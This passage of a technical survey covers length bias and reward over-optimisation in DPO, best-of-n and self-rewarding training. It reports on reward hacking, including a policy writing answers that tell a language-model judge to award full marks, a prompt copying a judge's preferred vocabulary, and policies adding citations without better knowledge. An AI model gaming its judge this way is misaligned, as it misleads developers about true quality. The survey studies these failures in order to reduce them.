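Some of that correlation follows from how DPO calculates the implicit reward. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-ratio for an answer is a sum:

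$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

On the policy's own answers, the average log-ratio per token is a KL divergence, so it is positive. The implicit reward sums these log-ratios over the answer, so longer answers tend to have higher implicit rewards.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the sum makes the loss depend on length, regardless of which answer is labeled as preferred. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both C and D by the same 0.02 nats. The increases add up to 8.4 nats for C and 1.8 for D. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap is 0.66, and the loss for preferring C is 0.42, compared with 0.69 if there were no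 gap. If D were the chosen answer, the loss would be 1.08.

They conclude that pairs with a longer chosen answer have inflated rewards and so contribute more to training. The second claim is doubtful, since DPO gives a pair less weight as its reward gap grows. But the update is also a sum over tokens, so most of it raises probabilities when the chosen answer is longer and lowers them when the rejected answer is longer.

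Their remedy, SamPO, gives the two sums the same number of terms. If the shorter answer has $T_m$ tokens, SamPO picks $T_m$ tokens at random from each answer and adds up only their log-ratios. To test it, the researchers took two subsets of UltraFeedback with 27,000 pairs each. In one, the chosen answer was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each subset and on the full dataset. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 49.7 before training.

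| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the chosen answers were the shorter ones, DPO cut the model's score on an instruction-following test from 37.2 to 6.0, while SamPO kept it at 33.9. Both methods used the same pairs, so DPO's loss function must account for most of the drop.

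In the main comparison on UltraFeedback, answers to AlpacaEval 2's questions averaged 262 tokens before training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO, so SamPO removed only about 30% of the growth in length. The rest presumably came from the labels or from a real need for longer answers. SamPO's length-controlled win rate was 17.6%, against 15.0% for DPO and 13.4% for Park and colleagues' penalty, which kept answers to 250 tokens. In a human evaluation of a much larger, 72-billion-parameter model, annotators accepted 78% of SamPO's answers and 72% of DPO's.

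Dividing each sum by the answer's length also removes the dependence on length. *Limite 1B* (2026), the report on a small language model, describes this length-normalised form of DPO. The developers set $\beta$ to 5, far above the usual 0.1, because a per-token average is much smaller than a sum over hundreds of tokens.

Averaging can also fail as a correction for length. Lu and colleagues tested SimPO, which uses average log-probabilities and no reference model, on Anthropic's dialogue data. The trained model's answers shrank to about 15 tokens. In one example, the preferred answer in the data offered to send some links, but the model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so an automatic evaluator can fail to notice that answers are too short as well as too long.

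### Choosing the shorter of two good answers

Developers can also correct for length before training, when they select the pairs. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* treats candidates with similar scores as equally good and uses length to decide between them. A parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets how similar the scores must be. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the chosen answer is the shortest one with a score between

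$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad S_{\max}.$$

The rejected answer is the longest in a band of the same width at the bottom of the range. With $\rho = 0$, the rule goes back to pairing the best answer with the worst.

In the example, C has the highest mean, 4.67, and D the lowest, 2.67. With $\rho = 0.2$, the top tier runs from 4.27 to 4.67 and includes A, at 4.33. A becomes the chosen answer because it has 180 words and C has 420. The bottom tier runs from 2.67 to 3.07 and contains only D, so the length gap in the pair shrinks from 330 words to 90. With $\rho = 0.1$, the top tier would start at 4.47, which excludes A, and C would remain the chosen answer. With $\rho = 0.5$, the two tiers would meet at 3.67, and B would be both chosen and rejected.

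Average answer length stayed nearly constant with this rule. Under ordinary self-rewarding, it was 1,943 characters before the loop and 1,983, 1,940, 1,967 and 2,005 after the four rounds. When the judge was trained as well, it ended at 2,003.

To see how much the rule mattered, the researchers repeated the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding with other settings.

| Setting in round 4 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters |
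|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 0$ | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
| Filter at 2,500 characters | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

Raising $\rho$, which sets the strength of the length correction, shortened the answers as intended. Simply filtering out answers over 2,500 characters lowered both win rates. The version with judge training needed a stronger correction, so developers can't reuse a value of $\rho$ from another experiment. Its answers averaged 2,212 characters at $\rho = 0$ and 2,003 at $\rho = 0.4$.

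The ablation turned the rule off for only one round, which made answers about 100 characters longer under ordinary self-rewarding. It doesn't show how long they would have become over four uncorrected rounds. Answers grew much faster in Yuan and colleagues' work, but that work started from a different model, Llama 2 70B, whose answers were only about half as long at first.

### When the evaluator shares the bias

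As $\rho$ increased from 0.1 to 0.3, the raw win rate fell by more than 3 points, while the length-controlled win rate rose slightly. Which rate is the better guide depends on why the evaluator preferred the longer answers.

AlpacaEval uses a language model as its evaluator, and such evaluators often favor longer answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for a group of 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate under GPT-4 correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in their answers. If the training judge and the evaluator both favor longer answers, the policy's answers get longer and its win rate rises, whether or not the answers are better. The evaluation then seems to confirm that the training worked. Using a different company's model as the evaluator doesn't help if it has the same preference.

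*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects the win rate for answer length. As described in *RainbowPO* (2024), it fits a logistic regression for each model to predict the evaluator's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length difference set to zero. For example, a model that wins 60% of comparisons has log-odds of 0.41. If the regression's length term contributes 0.3 of that, the corrected log-odds are 0.11 and the win rate is about 53%.

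Correcting for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from about 0.93 to 0.98. It can also change whether a model appears to be improving during training. The raw win rate of Zhou and colleagues' Mistral-7B-Instruct kept rising after its length-controlled win rate had peaked. Geng and colleagues saw a smaller effect when GPT-4o relabelled pairs they had labelled by model size. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the one trained on the size labels, and they think the length correction explains its low score on AlpacaEval 2.

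### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods correct the judge's scores directly. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the average reward a reward model gives to answers of about the same length, then subtracts it. This method needs no retraining and raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.1 points. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) instead trains the reward model so that its scores depend less on length. It reports that ordinary DPO on the corrected preferences gave better win rates and length control than Park and colleagues' modified loss.

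Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, added a length correction to self-rewarding with reinforcement learning. Their policy, based on Qwen3-8B, writes four answers to a prompt and compares them two at a time. An answer's reward is the share of all comparisons that it wins. With the length module, a win counts only if

$$0.8 < \frac{|y_{\text{win}}|}{|y_{\text{lose}}|} < 1.2,$$

and it counts for $|y_{\text{lose}}|/|y_{\text{win}}|$ instead of 1. A winner that is 10% longer than the loser earns 0.91, and one that is 10% shorter earns 1.11.

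When the researchers removed the module during training on summaries, the average output passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations, compared with about 600 when they kept it. This ablation covers only length, so it doesn't show how the module affected quality. On AlpacaEval 2, the trained policy's answers were slightly shorter than the starting model's, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. On story writing, however, the reported length rose by about 21%.

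The rule would discard almost every comparison in the example with four candidates. Only A and B are close enough in length, and even then a win for A would be discarded because its ratio is exactly 1.2. A win for B would count for 1.2. SERL samples a new group of answers at each step, so it can do without many of the comparisons, but the policy may learn very little from a prompt whose answers vary widely in length.

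### If the longer answer really is better

All these corrections assume that some of the preference for length is a mistake, but sometimes a longer answer is better because it covers a case that the shorter one leaves out or shows the working behind a result. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides what evaluators reward into two parts. Desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, doesn't depend on length, while "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, does. In its experiments, length affected verdicts through information mass. An evaluator that favours longer answers may therefore be responding to content that readers want.

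If longer answers are sometimes better, the corrections have different drawbacks. Park and colleagues' penalty deducts the same amount per token for every prompt, so with $\alpha = 0.01$, an extra 240 tokens lower the reward by 2.4 whether the user asked for a date or an essay. Subtracting the average reward at each length also removes the reward for any real quality that tends to come with length. SERL's module never counts comparisons between a full answer and a thin one, so the policy can't learn that the full answer is better. Similarly, the length-controlled win rate can't separate credit for padding from credit for useful detail.

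SamPO doesn't penalize length, but each update on C and D would use only 90 of C's 420 tokens. If a single sentence made C better, most updates would leave out most of that sentence's tokens. Averaging keeps every token, but the other 400 dilute the sentence's effect.

The selection rule with $\rho$ has the clearest limit on how far it can lower the chosen answer's score, which is never more than a share $\rho$ of the score range below the best one. In the example, replacing C with A gives up 0.33 points, less than the standard error of 0.47 on that difference. At $\rho = 0.4$, the possible loss would be 0.8 points, which is harder to dismiss as noise. A small $\rho$ is therefore probably the safest of these corrections when a developer doesn't know how much of the judge's preference is justified.

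*One Bias After Another* (2026) found overcorrection in several newer reward models. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models now penalise length, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one.

A correction can also push the policy towards a different fault. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a strong reward model, with a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to optimisation pressure moving from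 length to confidence. A simpler possibility is that the policy saved tokens by leaving out caveats and reasoning.

Either way, the correction would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only length. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference training and found that none had been published with enough evidence to rule out such a substitution.

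## How true quality falls as the judge's score rises

A judge can overvalue things other than length. To plan a training run, a developer needs to know how the judge's combined errors affect quality, and how far optimisation can go before they outweigh the gains. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022, using the output of their 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold score.

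Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each one on 90,000 comparisons, always labelling the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

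One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, so it is an imperfect judge too. Scores on individual prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

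### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO, which sets the penalty for drift.

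The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The other curve has slope $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats and requires about 150 samples.

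| $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 samples. After the peak, true quality falls slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, $n$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it also fitted new results from sampling up to 60,000 answers. The reinforcement-learning formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near the start of training.

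It also makes the peak hard to predict. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at about 403 nats. Raising $\beta$ by 10% moves it to 195 nats. A developer who can't locate the peak should err toward stopping early. According to the formula, stopping at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence keeps 85% of the maximum gain, while continuing to four times that divergence keeps 61%. For best-of-n, the figures are 75% and 0%.

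### What changes the curve

Larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement-learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More preference data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, whereas one pass over four times as many comparisons did.

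A policy with 6 billion parameters was no more prone to over-optimisation than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gaps between proxy and gold scores were similar. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The KL penalty increased the proxy score that the policy reached at a given divergence, but not the gold score. In effect, it only stopped training earlier, which a developer could do without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

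KL divergence also isn't comparable between the two methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and also to over-optimise, so a limit of 10 nats that works for best-of-n doesn't indicate what limit to set for PPO. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves were much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold peak.

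### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using four categories that Manheim and Garrabrant proposed in 2018.

**Regressional** effects come from noise. In the earlier example, answer C had the highest mean grade of four candidates, 4.67. The top answer on noisy grades has probably been lucky, so if the judge graded C again, we should expect a somewhat lower mean.

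**Extremal** effects appear when optimisation produces answers unlike those the judge scored reliably. Suppose a judge was trained on answers of 90 to 420 words, in which the longer ones were usually better. It may then give its highest scores to 2,000-word answers, even though readers don't want answers that long.

**Causal** effects occur when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Well-informed writers tend to get their facts right and cite sources, so many of the chosen answers contain citations. A policy trained on these pairs can learn to add citations without becoming better informed.

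**Adversarial** effects require a policy that actively manipulates its judge, for example by writing an answer that tells a language-model judge to award full marks. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and they caution that their curves may not hold for models that can.

Noise alone can't explain why the gold score falls. Let $X$ be an answer's true quality and $Z$ an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0, and let the proxy score be $X + Z$. Among answers with proxy score $s$, the average true quality is

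$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction is always positive, so expected quality rises with the proxy score. If the noise has the same variance as quality, expected quality rises by half as much as the proxy score.

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1. Picking the best of 16 answers with a perfect judge would raise quality by 1.77, and picking the best of 1,000 would raise it by 3.24. With the noisy judge, the gains are smaller, at 1.25 and 2.29, but they keep growing with the number of answers.

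This result depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. If a few errors are enormous, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and the gain from selection can shrink again. But as long as the errors are independent of quality, selection can't make the average answer worse than a random sample. That would require errors that favour bad answers.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, and take the decline of $\beta$ in larger proxies as a sign that larger ones score unusual answers more accurately. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) provides some support. In its tests, quality rose and then fell as $n$ increased under ordinary best-of-$n$, but kept improving when the method subtracted a penalty from the scores of atypical answers.

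### The same hump in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it might seem immune. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in their 2024 experiments with three loss functions. If $u$ is the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the losses for one pair are:

- DPO: $-\log\sigma(u)$
- IPO: $(u-1)^2$
- SLiC: $\max(0,\,1-u)$

DPO's loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. SLiC's loss stops falling at a gap of 1. IPO's loss rises again beyond that point, so IPO also narrows gaps that have grown too large.

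The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used three losses, including DPO and IPO, and seven values of $\beta$ or its equivalent for each. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones. For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or none. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to get worse almost immediately.

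With a weak KL constraint, the policies were usually at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Win rates then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. This is consistent with the short training runs in recent recipes, but those use other models and data, so a quarter of a pass is not a general rule. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly found that loosening the constraint improved the AlpacaEval 2 results of two 7-billion-parameter models at first, then worsened them once the constraint became too weak.

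Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data are enough to confirm a peak but not to choose between these two formulas, and with 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points.

Length accounts for part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues found that, on each policy's own answers, length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for smaller models and for policies under a tighter KL constraint. They suggest that models with little capacity or a tight constraint rely more on simple features. A tight constraint may therefore limit total drift but make length a larger share of it. Park and colleagues' length penalty did not prevent over-optimisation, and at low KL divergence it made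 the policy worse than one trained without the penalty.

Among policies of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs showed a clear relationship with the win rate. To detect a fall in quality, a developer has to sample answers and judge them independently.

### Over-optimising without a reward model

DPO trains no separate reward model, so the policy can't be optimized against flaws in one. But the DPO loss depends only on the answers in the pairs, while the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer. The loss therefore doesn't directly constrain how the policy spreads probability over answers outside the pairs.

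Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt a probability of 20% each, and all other answers share the remaining 60%. If training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6, the loss falls, as in the earlier example. The chosen answer now has a probability of 7.4% and the rejected one 0.05%. The other answers now share 92.6%, but the loss for this pair doesn't determine which of them gained, so the added probability might have gone to better answers or to nonsense.

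Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many policies minimise the loss, including some that favour answers absent from the data. Their simplest example has three possible answers and a dataset of two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. If the reference model gives the first two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too, regardless of how much probability it gives the third.

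They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through an artificial decision tree. All three losses moved substantial probability to paths absent from the training data. DPO's results varied considerably between repeated runs, as expected if the loss allows many solutions. A large language model generalises from far more pairs, so the toy experiment shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how severe it is in practice.

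Training on judged pairs can therefore fail because the judge prefers the wrong answer or because the policy generalises badly from correct labels. A better judge reduces only the first problem. Both problems may have contributed to the declines in the 2024 experiments, because people had labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results.

### How repeated rounds add up

Iterative DPO usually starts each round with the previous policy as its reference model. Suppose that the judge's score $r$ stays the same and that every round reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The first round multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The second does the same to the result. After $T$ rounds,

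$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\cdots e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The policy after $T$ rounds is exactly the optimum of a single round with a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta/T$, so three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are equivalent to one at about 0.033. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, describe this repeated reweighting as a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that starts each step where the last one ended. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same relationship within one round to estimate the best policy at one value of $\beta$ from the best policy at another.

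Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the judge scores one of them 0.1 higher because it sounds more confident. With $\beta = 0.1$, the confident answer's share of their combined probability rises from 50% to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. The penalty applies in every round, but it only slows this shift.

A developer who checks the KL divergence only within each round will miss how fast the total grows. If the judge's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, each round moves the policy $s^2/2\beta^2$ nats from that round's reference model. After $T$ rounds, the divergence from the original model is $T^2$ times as large, so four rounds of 1 nat each leave the policy 16 nats from where it began. The values of $d$ after these rounds are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If quality followed the best-of-n curve with coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and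 $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score after each round would be 0.75, 1.00, 0.75 and 0. In this illustration, a step of the same size raises quality in the second round and lowers it in the third.

Two experiments with updated reference models fit this account. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that updating the reference model each round worked much better than keeping the original, and explains that updating in effect optimises the reward without a penalty. The model's solutions also quickly became less varied. Removing the penalty probably helped because the training was on mathematics, where a judge can check final answers and so makes fewer errors to exploit. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* reports that persona traits could grow over repeated DPO when each cycle continued from the last model, unlike in runs that restarted from the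 initial model.

### Where real pairs depart from the ideal

The derivation assumes that DPO recovers the judge's score, which requires labels that follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities. If one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, it should win 52.5% of the time, and the loss is then lowest at an implicit-reward gap of 0.1. In practice, developers usually mark the higher-scoring answer as chosen every time. The loss then keeps falling however large the implicit-reward gap becomes, whether the scores differ by 0.1 or by 3. Given enough training, DPO would drive the rejected answer's probability towards zero at any $\beta$. The length of training, the learning rate and having to fit many pairs at once limit the change.

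Because of this last limit, how consistently the judge favours a feature across pairs matters more than how much the feature changes each score. If the longer answer wins 62% of otherwise comparable pairs, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.49 in favour of longer answers. If it wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A small bias in the judge can therefore have a large effect when it breaks ties between otherwise equal answers.

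Real rounds also use only a few samples per prompt. Shu and colleagues show that training on a fixed set of sampled answers can't reproduce the part of the ideal policy outside that set, however many passes it makes. If the samples cover a share $q$ of the ideal policy's probability, the best achievable objective falls short by $\beta\log(1/q)$. Sampling again from the updated policy can fill the gap. Their analysis is about finding rare correct solutions, but the same reasoning applies to rare answers that fool the judge. If such an answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it will appear among four candidates for about 0.4% of prompts. If it wins there and becomes more common, the next round will sample it more often. Repeated rounds can therefore find flaws in the judge that a single round at $\beta/T$ would miss.

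Errors also enter through the reference model. *TPMM-DPO* points out that if noisy labels bias the policy in one round, the next round starts from that biased policy and uses it as the reference. The penalty for drifting from the reference then discourages a return to the earlier behaviour.

In self-rewarding, the judge also changes between rounds, so the ideal policy after $T$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0$ times $e^{(r_1+\dots+r_T)/\beta}$, where $r_t$ is the score used in round $t$. Replacing the judge between rounds helps only if the new one makes different errors. Errors that differ between rounds partly cancel in the sum, while errors that persist accumulate as they would with a fixed judge.

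### Retraining the judge between rounds

A developer can also collect new labels on the updated policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict for $k$ such rounds, each covering an equal part of the distance $d$:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The added term is positive for $k > 1$. The peak moves to $k$ times its former distance, and its gold score is also $k$ times as high. This improvement can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected their assumptions to fail for short enough rounds.

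In the first systematic test, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found much smaller benefits. In each of four rounds, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label new answers to 1,000 instructions, trained proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO. After one round, the gold score fell below zero at divergences beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. But most methods gained little after the third round, and all still showed some over-optimisation.

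Training each new proxy on the labels from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model worked best. Averaging the earlier reward models worked less well than keeping the data, at least with the smaller proxies. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead of restarting, it over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the proxy had new data. They attribute this to lost variety, since a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time has little to learn from.

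These models are very small by current standards, and a small proxy is especially easy to exploit. Still, the results suggest that a better judge may not fix a policy whose true quality has already fallen.

### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model possible answers as having independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation $\sigma$, of which a share $p$ suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

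$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on $K$ explains why Gao and colleagues' curves rise with the square root of the divergence at first. The limit on $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal variables grows only as $\sqrt{2\log m}$. Once the KL budget exceeds the logarithmic term, further divergence can't raise this upper limit.

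More data therefore justifies only slightly more optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful budget by about 2.3 nats. To double the maximum gain when data is the limit, a developer would need to raise the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts from a fixed policy and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$, but a curve in $\log M$ explained nearly as much, 99.0%. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ also fit significantly better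 than $\log M$. The fits were slightly looser with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones.

There is good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but the evidence for the exact formula is less decisive. The experiment increased the amount of data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons.

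Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to pick the best $n$, which a developer without a gold score can't do. Their theorem bounds the best possible gain, but it doesn't predict how far quality will fall when optimisation continues past that point. They tested only best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

### When there is no hump

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy must eventually reduce true reward. Besides rising and then falling, quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline first and improve later, according to Wahi's summary of the paper's results in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The pattern depends on which answers the judge overrates and how common they are.

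Wahi gives an example with five possible answers. Their probabilities are 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The judge's scores are 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1, so it is nearly right about the common answers and badly wrong about the two rarest. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| $n$ | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
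| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If the judge instead gives its highest score to the most common answer, which is worthless, true quality falls from the start. Choosing the higher-scored of two samples cuts true quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

The example also shows that the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence is only an upper bound when answers can repeat. The highest-scoring answer has a probability of 0.5%, so a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of just 5.3 nats from the starting policy. The formula gives 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and keeps growing with $n$.

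Wahi uses the same five answers to compare three ways of optimising against a judge: training the model's weights, selecting among samples and rewriting the prompt. When the judge overrated the rare answers, quality rose and then fell under simplified versions of training and selection. The version of prompting could only shift probability towards rarer or more common answers, and only by a limited amount. It couldn't put all the probability on the rarest answer, which the judge scored highest, and it ended with a quality of 0.60. When the judge overrated the common answer, quality under the same method fell to 0.04, so none of the three is safest in general. These results are calculations on invented numbers, not tests of language models.

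Best-of-n, training and prompting differ in what a developer can control. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, and there is a known limit on how far its outputs can drift for any number of samples. Training can make a rare exploit routine on every prompt. A prompt is easy to read and undo, but its length is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behaviour. Wahi reports that a revised prompt in a production system copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

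A limit on KL divergence gives a weak guarantee for all three methods. If the judge's errors span a range of width $w$, Wahi shows that a divergence of $K$ nats can increase the average overestimate of quality by at most $w\sqrt{K/2}$. This bound is a tenth of the range at 0.02 nats and the whole range at 2 nats, where it no longer rules anything out. Best-of-n reaches 2 nats with about 19 samples.

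## Which of a judge's errors training finds

A limit on drift applies equally to all of a judge's errors, but some errors affect training more than others. An error matters only if it changes which answers are chosen or rejected, and a policy can exploit it only by writing text that triggers it. Length bias easily meets both conditions. Researchers have measured several other errors in language-model judges, some much easier for a policy to exploit than others.

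### The order of the answers

Judges vary widely in how much the order of two answers affects their choice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the pairs from MT-Bench in both orders. A judge with no position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Four judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, came within 1 percentage point of that, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.4 was 8 points off.

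Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal a judge's position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias, yet it gave almost exactly the same verdicts each time. Many judges also changed their verdicts more often on harder questions when the answers were swapped. The median judge did so on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so some of these judges may do better in normal use.

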